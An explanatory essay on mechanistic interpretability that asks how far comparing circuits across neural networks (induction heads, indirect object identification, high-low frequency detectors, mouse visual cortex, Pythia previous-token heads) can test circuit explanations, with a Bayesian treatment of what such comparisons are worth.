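# Testing explanations of neural network circuits by comparing them across models

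## What is a circuit explanation, and how is it tested in the network where it was found?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Engineers choose a network's architecture, data and training procedure, but nobody writes the algorithm it runs. Training sets the network's weights, which may number in the billions, and researchers have to work out afterwards what those weights compute. They often pick out a circuit, which is a small group of connected parts, and propose an explanation of how it carries out some task. Such explanations are easy to get wrong. One possible check is to look for a comparable circuit in another network or elsewhere in the same one. How much this check adds depends on what researchers can already learn from the original network.

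### Neurons, attention heads and features

A network is made of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those in earlier layers. A neuron is a unit within a layer. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, which in many networks replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the neuron's activation.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. At every position it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds its result to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all the layers communicate through it. Attention heads move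 information between positions. A head compares a "query" computed at the current position with a "key" computed at each position so far, attends most to the positions whose keys match the query, and copies some of what it reads there into the current position's stream. A typical layer also contains a block of neurons that works on each position separately.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, in the simplest case with a single neuron. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons that respond to curves in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. They also found a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and a car feature that has its own neuron in one layer but is spread across several neurons that mostly detect dogs in the next. They called this spreading superposition. A network can represent more features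 than it has neurons if each feature has its own direction, a pattern of activation across many neurons, and if features that share neurons seldom occur together. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition in language models as a hypothesis, partly because neurons that respond to several features can arise without it. Researchers commonly separate such features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to reconstruct activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list.

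### Two circuits, and the claims that go with them

A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together carry out a task. A circuit explanation is a claim about what algorithm the circuit runs and what each component contributes. The difference matters for testing because researchers can identify the right components and still be wrong about how they carry out the task.

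The induction circuit is the standard small example. It continues a sequence that has occurred before, so that after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" the model raises the probability of "sat". The circuit uses two attention heads. At the position of "sat", a previous-token head attends one step back and writes into the residual stream that the preceding token was "cat". At the second "cat", an induction head in a later layer forms a query that matches positions preceded by "cat". It therefore attends to "sat" rather than the earlier "cat", and copies "sat" towards the output. The same mechanism works for any pair of tokens. The circuit needs at least two layers of attention because the induction head has to read what the previous-token head wrote.

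Elhage and colleagues tested this account in a small two-layer transformer. They fed the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, so that knowledge of English could not help, and the heads attended where the account predicted. They also checked its predictions about the weights. The part of an induction head that determines where it attends should match a token with itself, and the part that determines what it copies should favour the token it reads. Every induction head in the model showed both properties strongly. Weights are much harder to analyse in larger models, so *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random sequences. A head that meets this definition may not use the same mechanism. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues,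 2025) has since described a fairly simple structure in the weights behind the head. It proves that training in a simplified transformer stays within 19 dimensions of the space of possible weights, and finds that three of these dimensions account for the head's emergence.

The other running example is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, does this. They proposed a three-step algorithm: find all the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. They assigned these steps to 26 heads in seven classes. At the second "John", Duplicate Token Heads signal that the name has already occurred. S-Inhibition Heads carry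 that signal to the end of the sentence, where it keeps the Name Mover Heads from attending to "John". The Name Mover Heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The circuit also includes induction heads, but here their output marks the repeated name and its position, so a head's usual role is not enough to tell us what it does in a new task.

### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation means switching a component off, or replacing its output, to see what changes. Setting the output to zero is crude and gives noisy results because later components may depend on its average value. Wang and colleagues instead replaced each head's output with its mean over sentences built on the same template but containing three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name occurs twice but keeps the information about the grammar.

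Activation patching is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one component's activation with the saved value, and checks whether the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for each component shows where the model processes the landmark. The method can't detect components that behave identically on both prompts, even if the model's output depends on them.

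The direction of copying also matters. Suppose the model answers a clean prompt correctly and a corrupted prompt incorrectly. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run shows which of them suffice to restore the correct answer, while copying corrupted activations into the clean run shows which ones the answer depends on. If a component needs both of two inputs, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one does not restore the behaviour. If either input is enough, restoring one restores the behaviour, but corrupting one at a time has no effect, so both look unimportant.

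IOI is a real example of this. The usual measure is the logit difference. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before it converts scores into probabilities, and subtracting the logit of "John" from that of "Mary" shows how strongly the model prefers the right name. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends this measure, in part because it can also detect components that push against the right answer. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. Wang and colleagues then ablated all the Name Mover Heads, which are supposed to write that name. The difference fell by only 5%, to about 3.4, because other heads had taken over the copying. Judged by this ablation alone, the Name Mover Heads would have looked almost irrelevant. The researchers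 added eight of the heads that had taken over to the circuit as Backup Name Mover Heads.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Because of such surprises, Wang and colleagues set three standards for a circuit as a whole. F(M) is the logit difference of the full model, and F(C) is the logit difference of the circuit alone, with everything outside it ablated.

- **Faithfulness** requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model, so that |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
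- **Completeness** requires the two to stay close when the same parts are missing from both. For every subset K of the circuit, the circuit without K should perform about as well as the model without K.
- **Minimality** requires every component to earn its place: for each one there must be some set of other components whose removal makes its own removal matter.

The completeness test detects redundant circuits that an explanation leaves out. If a model runs two identical circuits in parallel and either is enough for the task, an explanation containing only one of them is still perfectly faithful. But when that circuit is removed from both the model and the explanation, the model can still do the task with the other circuit, while the explanation has no components left.

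The IOI circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's, which amounts to 87% of the model's performance. Every head passed the minimality test, though some had an effect of only about 1% of the original logit difference. In the completeness tests, removing random subsets or whole classes of heads revealed no serious gap between the circuit and the model, but a search for subsets that would expose one found some where the two differed by up to 3.09, nearly as much as the original logit difference.

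Researchers still use these standards, with altered formulas. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that the circuit retains, measured from a baseline with everything ablated, and completeness is the share that survives when the circuit itself is ablated. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. A circuit can do well on the first measure and poorly on the second. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) extracted circuits for 16 prompts, and 15 of the circuits reached a faithfulness of at least 0.95 with no more than 50 neurons. For some prompts, however, ablating the small circuit left much of the predicted token's probability in place, which suggests redundant pathways. A higher faithfulness score is also not always better. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a set of 79 heads kept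 about 60% of the model's margin, while a set of 189 did better than the intact model. This can happen when the omitted parts were, on balance, suppressing the answer.

The scores also depend on how the experimenter ablates. The same paper found that a poorly chosen reference for the replacement activations could shift results by up to one nat, which multiplies or divides the odds by about 2.7. The first version of one of the paper's own controls contained this mistake.

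Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar standards into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. Two came from transformers compiled from written programs, so the correct circuits were known, and both passed all three of the strictest tests. The induction circuit passed two. The IOI circuit passed none, and the researchers could delete about 20% of its connections with little loss of faithfulness. But it was more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model, so its parts were not arbitrary. I think the IOI circuit is a good approximation with imprecise boundaries, if the word "circuit" is used loosely.

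### Seven arguments for a curve detector

Scores like these mainly test whether the explanation includes the right components. One way to test whether each component does what the explanation claims is to use the explanation to predict new behavior. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-2 small finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, then repeating the other name should confuse it. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Inserting a sentence about John had no such effect. They acknowledged that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

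Olah and colleagues made a broader case for the curve detectors in InceptionV1, with seven arguments:

1. **Feature visualization.** They optimised images to make the neurons fire as strongly as possible, and the results were curves.
2. **Dataset examples.** The photographs that made a neuron fire strongly contained curves in the expected orientation. Those that made it fire moderately tended to contain flawed or tilted ones.
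3. **Synthetic examples.** The neurons responded to drawn curves near their preferred orientation, and did not respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
4. **Joint tuning.** As the researchers rotated a photograph, one neuron gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next orientation started. Together the neurons cover the full circle.
5. **Feature implementation.** The weights leading into a curve detector spell out a method: earlier detectors of a similar orientation excite it at each point along the curve, and those of the opposite orientation inhibit it.
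6. **Feature use.** The later neurons that draw on curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, all of which involve curves.
7. **A handwritten circuit.** The researchers set all the weights by hand, following their own account of the algorithm, and the result closely mimicked the learned neurons.

Writing the circuit by hand is the most demanding of these tests, because nobody can turn a vague explanation into working weights. If the handwritten circuit works, the proposed algorithm is enough to produce the behaviour, but the trained neurons may still do other things. Olah and colleagues mentioned many smaller weights whose role they did not understand.

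### What one network cannot settle

GPT-2 small came from one training run, and a run with a different seed, the random starting point of training, might have produced another solution. Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup heads exist because of dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. If so, a model trained without dropout might have no backup heads, and its circuit would need a different explanation, but experiments on GPT-2 small alone cannot test this.

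Passing a test also does not rule out other explanations that would have passed it. Wang and colleagues tried a simpler IOI circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that push against the right answer, and it came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than their preferred circuit. Removing whole classes of heads showed that the simpler circuit was less complete, but the deliberate search for bad subsets found similarly large failures in both circuits. Barez and colleagues list identifiability, or whether the evidence singles out one explanation, among the things that remain difficult to establish for circuits. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that every result holds only for the kind of prompt that the researchers tried.

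The idea that other networks might help goes back to *Zoom In*, where Olah and colleagues proposed what became known as the universality hypothesis: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They had seen curve detectors and a few other simple features in several image models, but called this evidence "anecdotal" and the claim speculative. They wrote that if the strongest form of the hypothesis held, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features, but if it were mostly false, they would have to study a handful of important models one by one. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak version, in which networks converge on similar algorithms but may encode them differently, from a strong version, in which internal representations also converge. They find more support for the weak version.

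## What can a second network show that the first cannot?

Wang and colleagues had two candidate circuits for the same task in GPT-2 small, and their tests did not clearly distinguish between the two. A second network can help in such cases if the rival explanations lead to different predictions about what it contains.

Some claims can only be tested with a second network. For example, finding out whether dropout caused GPT-2 small to develop backup heads requires training a similar model without dropout and looking for backup heads in it.

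Most circuit explanations, by contrast, state what the parts of one particular network compute. In principle, that network's own weights and activations should be enough to determine whether such an explanation is correct. Another network offers only indirect evidence, and the strength of that evidence depends on an extra assumption.

### The bridging assumption

Suppose researchers have explained a circuit in network A and want to check the explanation against network B. They can use it to predict what B contains only if they assume that B solves the task the same way. If the explanation and the assumption are both true, B should contain components with the same roles, connected in the same pattern. The researchers also need to define "the same way", since two circuits can share an algorithm and differ in every weight.

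If the researchers can't find those components in B, they don't yet know why. The explanation of A may be false, or it may be true and B may use another method. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment in physics never tests a hypothesis alone, only together with the assumptions that connect it to the observation.

Researchers may also find the predicted components in B even though the explanation of A is false. The prediction may have been so loose that most networks would satisfy it, or the researchers may have misread both networks in the same way.

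### How much a match is worth

Bayes' rule shows how these possibilities trade off. Let E be the explanation of the circuit in A, and M the finding that B matches the prediction. Then

P(E | M) = P(M | E) × P(E) / [P(M | E) × P(E) + P(M | not E) × P(not E)]

The numbers in this example are invented, and only their proportions matter. Suppose researchers testing the IOI explanation start undecided, so P(E) = 0.5, and predict that B has some heads that attend to names. The probability that B has such heads is 0.8 if the explanation is right, and still 0.4 if it is wrong, because many language models would have them anyway. If the prediction holds, P(E) rises to (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4), or about 0.67.

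Suppose they now predict, more specifically, that B has heads that copy the unrepeated name, and that cutting off the signal from another group of heads makes the copying heads attend to the repeated name instead. This prediction can fail in more ways, so its likelihood is only 0.7 even if the explanation is right. If the explanation is wrong, a match would be a strange coincidence, with a likelihood of perhaps 0.05. A match therefore raises P(E) to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.025), or 0.93.

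| Prediction about B | Likelihood if E is right | Likelihood if E is wrong | P(E) after a match | P(E) after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Specific | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| Specific, but B may well use another method | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.42 |

A failed prediction does about the same damage in the first two rows, so the researchers gain a good deal by making a specific prediction and risk almost nothing extra.

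The third row shows the effect of the bridging assumption. The 0.7 in the second row could come from a 75% chance that B solves the task as A does. If it does, and the explanation is right, the prediction holds 90% of the time. If B uses another method, the prediction holds 10% of the time, so the overall probability is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. When the chance of a shared method is only 25%, the same calculation gives 0.3. A match is still strong evidence for the explanation, because the prediction would rarely hold if the explanation were false. A mismatch is now only weak evidence about A, because a difference between the networks could easily explain it.

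To refute an explanation, researchers want a network B that closely resembles A, because the bridging assumption is then most likely to hold. But a close resemblance also makes a match less informative.

### Networks that share data and architecture

A specific match in network B multiplies the odds on the explanation by 14 (0.7 divided by 0.05). A specific match in network C can multiply them by 14 again only if the two matches are independent once we fix whether the explanation is true. Multiplying twice would bring the odds to 196 to 1 and P(E) to 0.995.

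Suppose every photograph of a cow in a dataset also shows grass, and researchers have mistaken a grass neuron in A for a cow neuron. Any network trained on those photographs is likely to develop a neuron that looks like a cow detector. If B matched for this reason and C differs from B only in its seed, C will almost certainly match too. If the likelihood of a match in C is 0.95 when the explanation is right and 0.9 when it is wrong, the second match raises P(E) from 0.933 to 0.937.

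Repeating the comparison over many seeds only tests whether the circuit was an accident of a single training run. Researchers need a network with a different architecture to rule out a by-product of the layer design, and one trained on different photographs to rule out a quirk of the photographs. These comparisons may also share the same researchers and tools. If a visualization method makes grass neurons look like cow neurons, it will do so in every network they apply it to.

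### The standard set in *Zoom In*

When Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis, researchers already accepted that the first layer of an image model learns Gabor filters, which respond to small striped patches at a particular angle. Earlier work had also found highly correlated neurons in different networks, but Olah and colleagues did not think correlation was enough to show that the neurons detected the same feature. A detector for fur texture in one network could be highly correlated with a sophisticated detector for dog bodies in another, even though these are importantly different features. Dogs have fur, and InceptionV1's training set, ImageNet, has about a hundred kinds of dog, so the two neurons would respond to many of the same images. A photograph of a fur coat would distinguish them by activating the fur detector but not the dog detector.

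They therefore described a proper comparison. Researchers would first characterise several features and show that those same features, not just correlated ones, form in many models. To extend the claim to circuits, they would find the corresponding features in several successive layers of each model and show that the same pattern of weights connects them. This second test is much harder to pass by luck. A fur detector and a dog-body detector may fire on the same photographs, but only the dog-body detector should draw on detectors for heads and legs.

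*Zoom In* did not meet this standard, and it acknowledged as much by calling its evidence anecdotal. It showed curve detectors from four image classifiers of different design: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. It also reported a couple of such low-level features in networks trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, instead of ImageNet. But it worked through its seven arguments for curve detectors only in InceptionV1, and for the other networks it offered pictures of neurons that looked alike.

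Curve detectors are also a fairly weak test, because anyone designing a vision system might include them and neuroscientists believe that animals have them. In the table's terms, the likelihood of finding something like a curve detector in B is high whether or not the account of A's curve detectors is correct. A feature that nobody expected would be more informative.

### High-low frequency detectors in four image networks

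Spatial frequency is how finely light and dark alternate across an image. A woven cloth in sharp focus has a high spatial frequency, and a blurred background has a low one. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), a follow-up to *Zoom In*, describes fifteen neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 that respond to high frequency on one side of their field of view and low frequency on the other. Each responds most strongly to a narrow range of orientations, and together they cover the full circle. The photographs that activate them often show a detailed object against a blurred background, such as the feathers on a hummingbird's head. They also fire where the texture changes within a single object, such as between the brushed metal of a music player and its shiny screen, so they don't detect only object boundaries.

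The follow-up also explains how the network builds these detectors. The weights mostly support the account that it takes parts with no orientation and arranges them in space. The plausible alternative was that it assembles each detector from parts that already have an orientation. The strongest inputs to every detector come from the same two groups of neurons, one responding to high-frequency texture and the other to low-frequency texture. In each detector, the high-frequency group excites one side and inhibits the other, and the low-frequency group does the reverse. Rotating this arrangement gives the detector for another orientation.

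"High-Low Frequency Detectors" extracted the two groups from InceptionV1 with non-negative matrix factorisation, a method that breaks a table of weights into a few additive parts. The groups might have been a product of InceptionV1's design, because the network passes its signal between the two layers through a small number of channels, and that bottleneck has nearly the same mathematical form as the factorisation. More work on InceptionV1 could hardly have removed this doubt, since the network always has the bottleneck. The same analysis of AlexNet and of versions of InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50 again found one high-frequency and one low-frequency group with almost symmetrical weights. The paper reports that similar groups appear in models without the bottleneck.

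The detectors also appear at similar depths, between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers of InceptionV1, AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50. In each network they are individual neurons, so the researchers did not have to combine several neurons to find a match.

This comparison comes much closer to the standard in *Zoom In* than the one for curve detectors, because it covers both the features and the weights connecting them to the previous layer. The article traces connections to the next layer only in InceptionV1, where eight of the twenty neurons most strongly connected to these detectors help to find boundaries. It also gives no measure of how similar the counterparts are, or of how similar two unrelated neurons would be.

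The networks provide only partly independent evidence. Their architectures differ, but most of them learned from ImageNet. One version of AlexNet learned from Places instead, and there the paper reports only "candidate" detectors for three orientations, which is weaker evidence than a full family. Places, like ImageNet, consists of photographs, in which camera lenses blur whatever is out of focus. The paper suggests that an artificial dataset might produce no such detectors.

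### A comparison with mouse visual cortex

A brain would provide more independent evidence than a second artificial network. *Zoom In* suggested that artificial networks might predict features that neuroscientists had not yet seen and could then find in animals. Olah and colleagues thought such a success would be extremely strong evidence for universality, and some neuroscientists had told them that high-low frequency detectors were a good candidate.

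Six years later, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) reported something similar in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. They studied neurons in the first cortical area that processes vision and wanted a general way to find which changes to an image leave a neuron's response intact, rather than to search for one particular feature.

On the first day of each experiment, the researchers showed an awake mouse 5,100 photographs for half a second each and recorded thousands of neurons through a microscope that detects their activity as light. Overnight they trained artificial networks to predict each neuron's response to any image. Across 33,714 neurons in 14 mice, the median correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.71, after correction for noise. They then used these networks, a "digital twin" of the neurons, to generate the image that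 should excite each neuron most, plus 20 others that were as different from one another as possible while still producing at least 85% of the maximum response in the model. The next day they showed these images to the same neurons.

In 500 neurons from eight mice, the varied images produced on average 75% of the response to the best image, a little below the predicted 85%. Control images that were closer to the best image pixel by pixel produced much weaker responses, so the neurons tolerated specific kinds of change.

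For many neurons, the varied images had the same two-part structure: one part of the neuron's field of view had to contain a fixed pattern, while the other could contain any piece of a particular texture. Neurons responded to new images with this structure at 86% of the level for the original varied images, compared with 31% for images made entirely from shifted texture. About three-quarters of the neurons preferred a higher spatial frequency in the texture part than in the fixed part.

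Ding and colleagues then used the digital twin to test how neurons respond to boundaries. They took outlines of birds from photographs and filled the bird and background with different stripes. For 99.1% of 1,200 randomly chosen neurons, the image that excited the neuron most contained a boundary. The two sides differed in frequency alone for 39.2% of the neurons, in orientation alone for 21.6%, and in both for 38.3%. Simulated cells of the two textbook types mostly preferred a single set of stripes.

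The mouse neurons resemble InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors, but only loosely. Both respond to fine texture beside coarser texture, which seems to help with finding the edges of objects. However, the low-frequency side of an InceptionV1 detector responds to low frequency in general, while the corresponding part of a mouse neuron responds to a specific pattern. The mouse neurons' frequency preference was also weak in tests on natural images. The median correlation between a neuron's predicted response and the frequency was 0.09 for the texture part and −0.14 for the fixed part. A fifth of the mouse neurons responded most to boundaries where only the orientation changed, whereas high-low frequency detectors respond to a change in frequency.

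There is less evidence for the circuit behind the feature. Ding and colleagues used a separate map of the connections between mouse neurons and found that cells tend to tolerate more variation than the cells that feed them. That fits a system that builds complex features from simpler ones. But the explanation of InceptionV1 would predict that a high-frequency group and a low-frequency group supply opposite sides of the same cell's receptive field, and the finding does not show this.

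The mouse is not fully independent evidence either. It did not learn to see from ImageNet, but its digital twin is a convolutional network, the same broad type as InceptionV1, and was trained on the mouse's responses to ImageNet photographs. To guard against this, Ding and colleagues showed the synthetic images to living animals and checked that a different model architecture gave similar images. The evidence for the preference for boundaries, however, comes only from the model.

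This evidence makes it more plausible that vision systems commonly represent contrast in spatial frequency. It is weaker than the "extremely strong evidence" *Zoom In* described, because *Zoom In* never specified how close a biological counterpart would have to be. With loose criteria, the probability of a match is well above 0.05 even if the explanation is wrong.

### The car circuit

The other case, the circuit that *Zoom In* used to introduce superposition, went the opposite way. InceptionV1 has a clean car neuron that responds to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom, but one layer later the network spreads the car feature over dog neurons. Olah and colleagues inferred that this saves space, since a later layer can still distinguish cars from dogs. They took the earlier clean neuron as evidence, because a network that simply couldn't separate cars from dogs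 would not have one.

This explanation implies that something later in the network uses the stored feature. *Zoom In* argued that a later layer could do so, but did not identify a neuron that does. Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and found the circuit with Chris Olah in 2019, rejected the interpretation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026. He writes that "nothing reads that combination" and that the circuit shows ordinary generalisation and composition. He adds that it was the only such circuit he ever saw, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second one. *Zoom In*, by contrast, listed superposition among the patterns that Cammarata and his co-authors had seen repeatedly in InceptionV1 and other models.

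Whether anything uses the combination depends on InceptionV1's own weights, so answering that question requires no comparison with another network. If Cammarata is right, the original explanation fails on this point. The lack of a second example is much weaker evidence, because it depends on how many people looked. By Cammarata's account, the belief in superposition led much of the field to stop studying neurons directly and train sparse autoencoders instead, which made those researchers unlikely to come across another car circuit.

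He has also revised his view of the neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, he now believes that it detects a V shape common to both. *Zoom In* had considered a shared feature and ruled it out because the visualizations showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. These opposite readings of the same neuron come from overlapping authors. Whichever reading is wrong, a matching neuron in a second network would not have prevented the mistake, because they would have brought the same expectations to it.

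Cammarata's comparison across networks bears more directly on superposition. If networks mix unrelated features because they run short of neurons, smaller networks should mix more of them. He trained versions of an improved InceptionV1 over a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that the smaller ones did not mix more. They had broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while the large ones had separate neurons for specific cars. He also reports that changing the architecture, while keeping the size and training data the same, made 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

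This is a better test than waiting for a second car circuit, because the two accounts predict different results and he varied the quantity that matters. But the series uses the improved architecture, and the original still produces messy late layers when he retrains it. A defender of superposition could say the improved network never runs short of room in the relevant sense. He also judged for himself whether neurons were easy to interpret, and he calls the essay a working hypothesis.

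According to the news summary, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objects that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall picture. These published replies raise reasonable objections to the essay's optimism about large models, but they don't specifically address its claim about the car circuit.

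The car circuit also doesn't establish what happens in language models, where the evidence is newer and mixed. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describes language model neurons as sparse and predictable. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. In contrast, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons for each token as the smallest. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream even if the neurons are free of it.

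## When do two circuits count as the same?

Before researchers look for a circuit in network B, they have to decide what would count as finding it. They can't rely on the layer and head numbers from network A. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, imagines a team that finds two heads that track noun phrases in Pythia-14M, a model with six layers of four heads each. They are heads 1 and 2 of layer 4. Pythia is a family of open language models in several sizes, and its developers also released copies saved during training and, for the smaller sizes, versions trained from several seeds. If the team retrained Pythia-14M from another seed, they would have no reason to expect the same two heads to track noun phrases.

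All the heads in a layer read from the same residual stream and add their results to it. Their numbering is arbitrary, since swapping heads 1 and 2 along with their weights would not change what the model computes. Layer numbers are informative because a head can use only what earlier layers have written. But layer 4 is two-thirds of the way through a six-layer model and one-sixth of the way through a 24-layer one, so it is not obvious which layers correspond across models.

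### Strong and weak universality

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes strong from weak universality. In the strong version, the same specific features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. In the weak version, models share common principles, but the features and circuits that implement them are somewhat arbitrary. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) lists the random seed, architecture and training settings among the factors that could make circuits vary.

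Chughtai and colleagues found the weak kind in small networks that learned to combine two rearrangements of a set of objects into one. They concluded that every network used the same method, which converts each rearrangement into a matrix and multiplies the matrices. Several systems of matrices work for this purpose, and networks that differed only in their random seed learned different ones. Some used a single system and others used several. The circuits all came from one family, but a researcher couldn't have predicted from one network which members of the family the next would contain.

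If only weak universality holds, the explanation of a circuit in A can predict only that B contains some member of a family of circuits. This is a weaker test, since more networks would pass it even if the explanation were wrong. It's still a real test if the researchers define the family before they look at B, but the prediction can't fail if they stretch the family to fit whatever they find there. Chughtai and colleagues could define the family in advance because the possible systems of matrices form a finite list. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways to solve indirect object identification.

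The verdict also depends on what the researchers compare. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) separates four kinds of universality:

- Functional: the networks give the same outputs for the same inputs.
- Algorithmic: they reach those outputs by the same steps.
- Representational: they hold the same information, such as each token's position in the text.
- Implementation: individual components in each network do the same specialised job, as induction heads do.

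Two networks can match on the first three and differ on the fourth, for example if one uses a single neuron for a job that the other spreads over many. One of the tasks in *A Toy Model of Universality* was modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* later concluded that networks converge on the same algorithm and geometry for this task, whatever their architecture or seed. This is compatible with the earlier finding that networks learn different matrices, because the newer paper compares the overall shape of the representations instead of individual features.

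### Five axes of correspondence

Neuroscientists have a similar problem, since no two brains have the same cells. They classify cells by what they do, where they are, what they connect to and when they develop. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five such "axes of correspondence" for language models. The example claims below apply them to induction heads.

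| Axis | What the models have in common | Example claim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | What the components do | Both models have heads that attend to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token |
| Positional | Where the components are, in absolute or relative terms | In both models, these heads are about halfway through the layers |
| Developmental | When the components appear in training | In both models, they appear after about 2 billion tokens |
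| Relational | How the components interact with others | In both models, they read what previous-token heads wrote in an earlier layer |
| Configurational | The geometry of the weights or activations | In both models, their weights lie in the same region of the space of possible weights |

Trott says earlier work supports the first four kinds of claim for induction heads, but he knows of no study that has tested the fifth. He thinks function is probably the only axis on which two circuits must agree to count as doing the same thing. Agreement on the other axes adds confidence, and a disagreement can be informative if it follows from another difference between the models.

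The axes differ in how well they would expose a wrong explanation. The relational axis is close to the standard for circuits in *Zoom In*, which a wrong explanation would rarely meet by chance. The developmental axis is much weaker, because two components with different functions can appear at the same time. Trott cites evidence that several kinds of specialised circuit begin to form between about 2 and 10 billion training tokens.

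### Previous-token heads in 36 models

To try out two of the axes, Trott looked for heads that attend to the previous token, which he calls 1-back heads. He chose them because they are simple and probably useful to any language model. If even these heads don't correspond across seeds, more complicated circuits are unlikely to. He used nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters) and measured each model at 16 points in training.

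He gave the models sentences from ten English stories and calculated a score for every head:

R_h = [A_h(2, 1) + A_h(3, 2) + … + A_h(n, n − 1)] / (n − 1)

n is the number of tokens in the sentence, and A_h(i, i − 1) is the share of head h's attention from token i that goes to the token just before it. The sum starts at the second token because the first has no predecessor. A head that always attends one step back scores 1. On a 20-token sentence, a head that spreads its attention evenly over the current token and all earlier ones scores about 0.14.

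In all four sizes, the highest score in the model began to rise sharply at around 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. A single curve with training time as its only input accounted for 95% of the variation across all the models. The larger models started slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached higher scores. The average correlation between two models' trajectories was 0.99 for seeds of the same size and 0.95 for different sizes.

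These correlations make the agreement look more precise than it is. Any two curves that stay flat and then climb at roughly the same time will correlate strongly. Pythia also has no saved checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so the climb could come a few hundred steps later in one seed than in another without showing up in the data.

The heads' positions were less consistent. In the smallest model, the strongest 1-back heads formed in layer 3 in some seeds and in layer 4 in others. Across model sizes, there was only some evidence of a peak in the middle layers. Unlike the timing results, the positional results also changed when Trott used another measure, which divides a head's attention to the previous token by its attention to the current one.

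Using a different method, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) found more regularity in position in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They trained small GPT-style models repeatedly from different seeds and searched each one for the head with attention patterns most similar to a given head's. The best match was usually in the same layer, but for heads in the middle layers it was more often in a neighbouring layer, which fits the shift between layers 3 and 4 that Trott saw.

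Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) also found evidence against the regularity in timing. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, they tested ten seeds of five Pythia sizes on continuing a repeated sequence of numbers, and recorded the first checkpoint at which each model gave the right answer. This checkpoint varied widely between seeds of the same size, and some of the smaller models never gave the right answer. They found similar variation for an IOI sentence.

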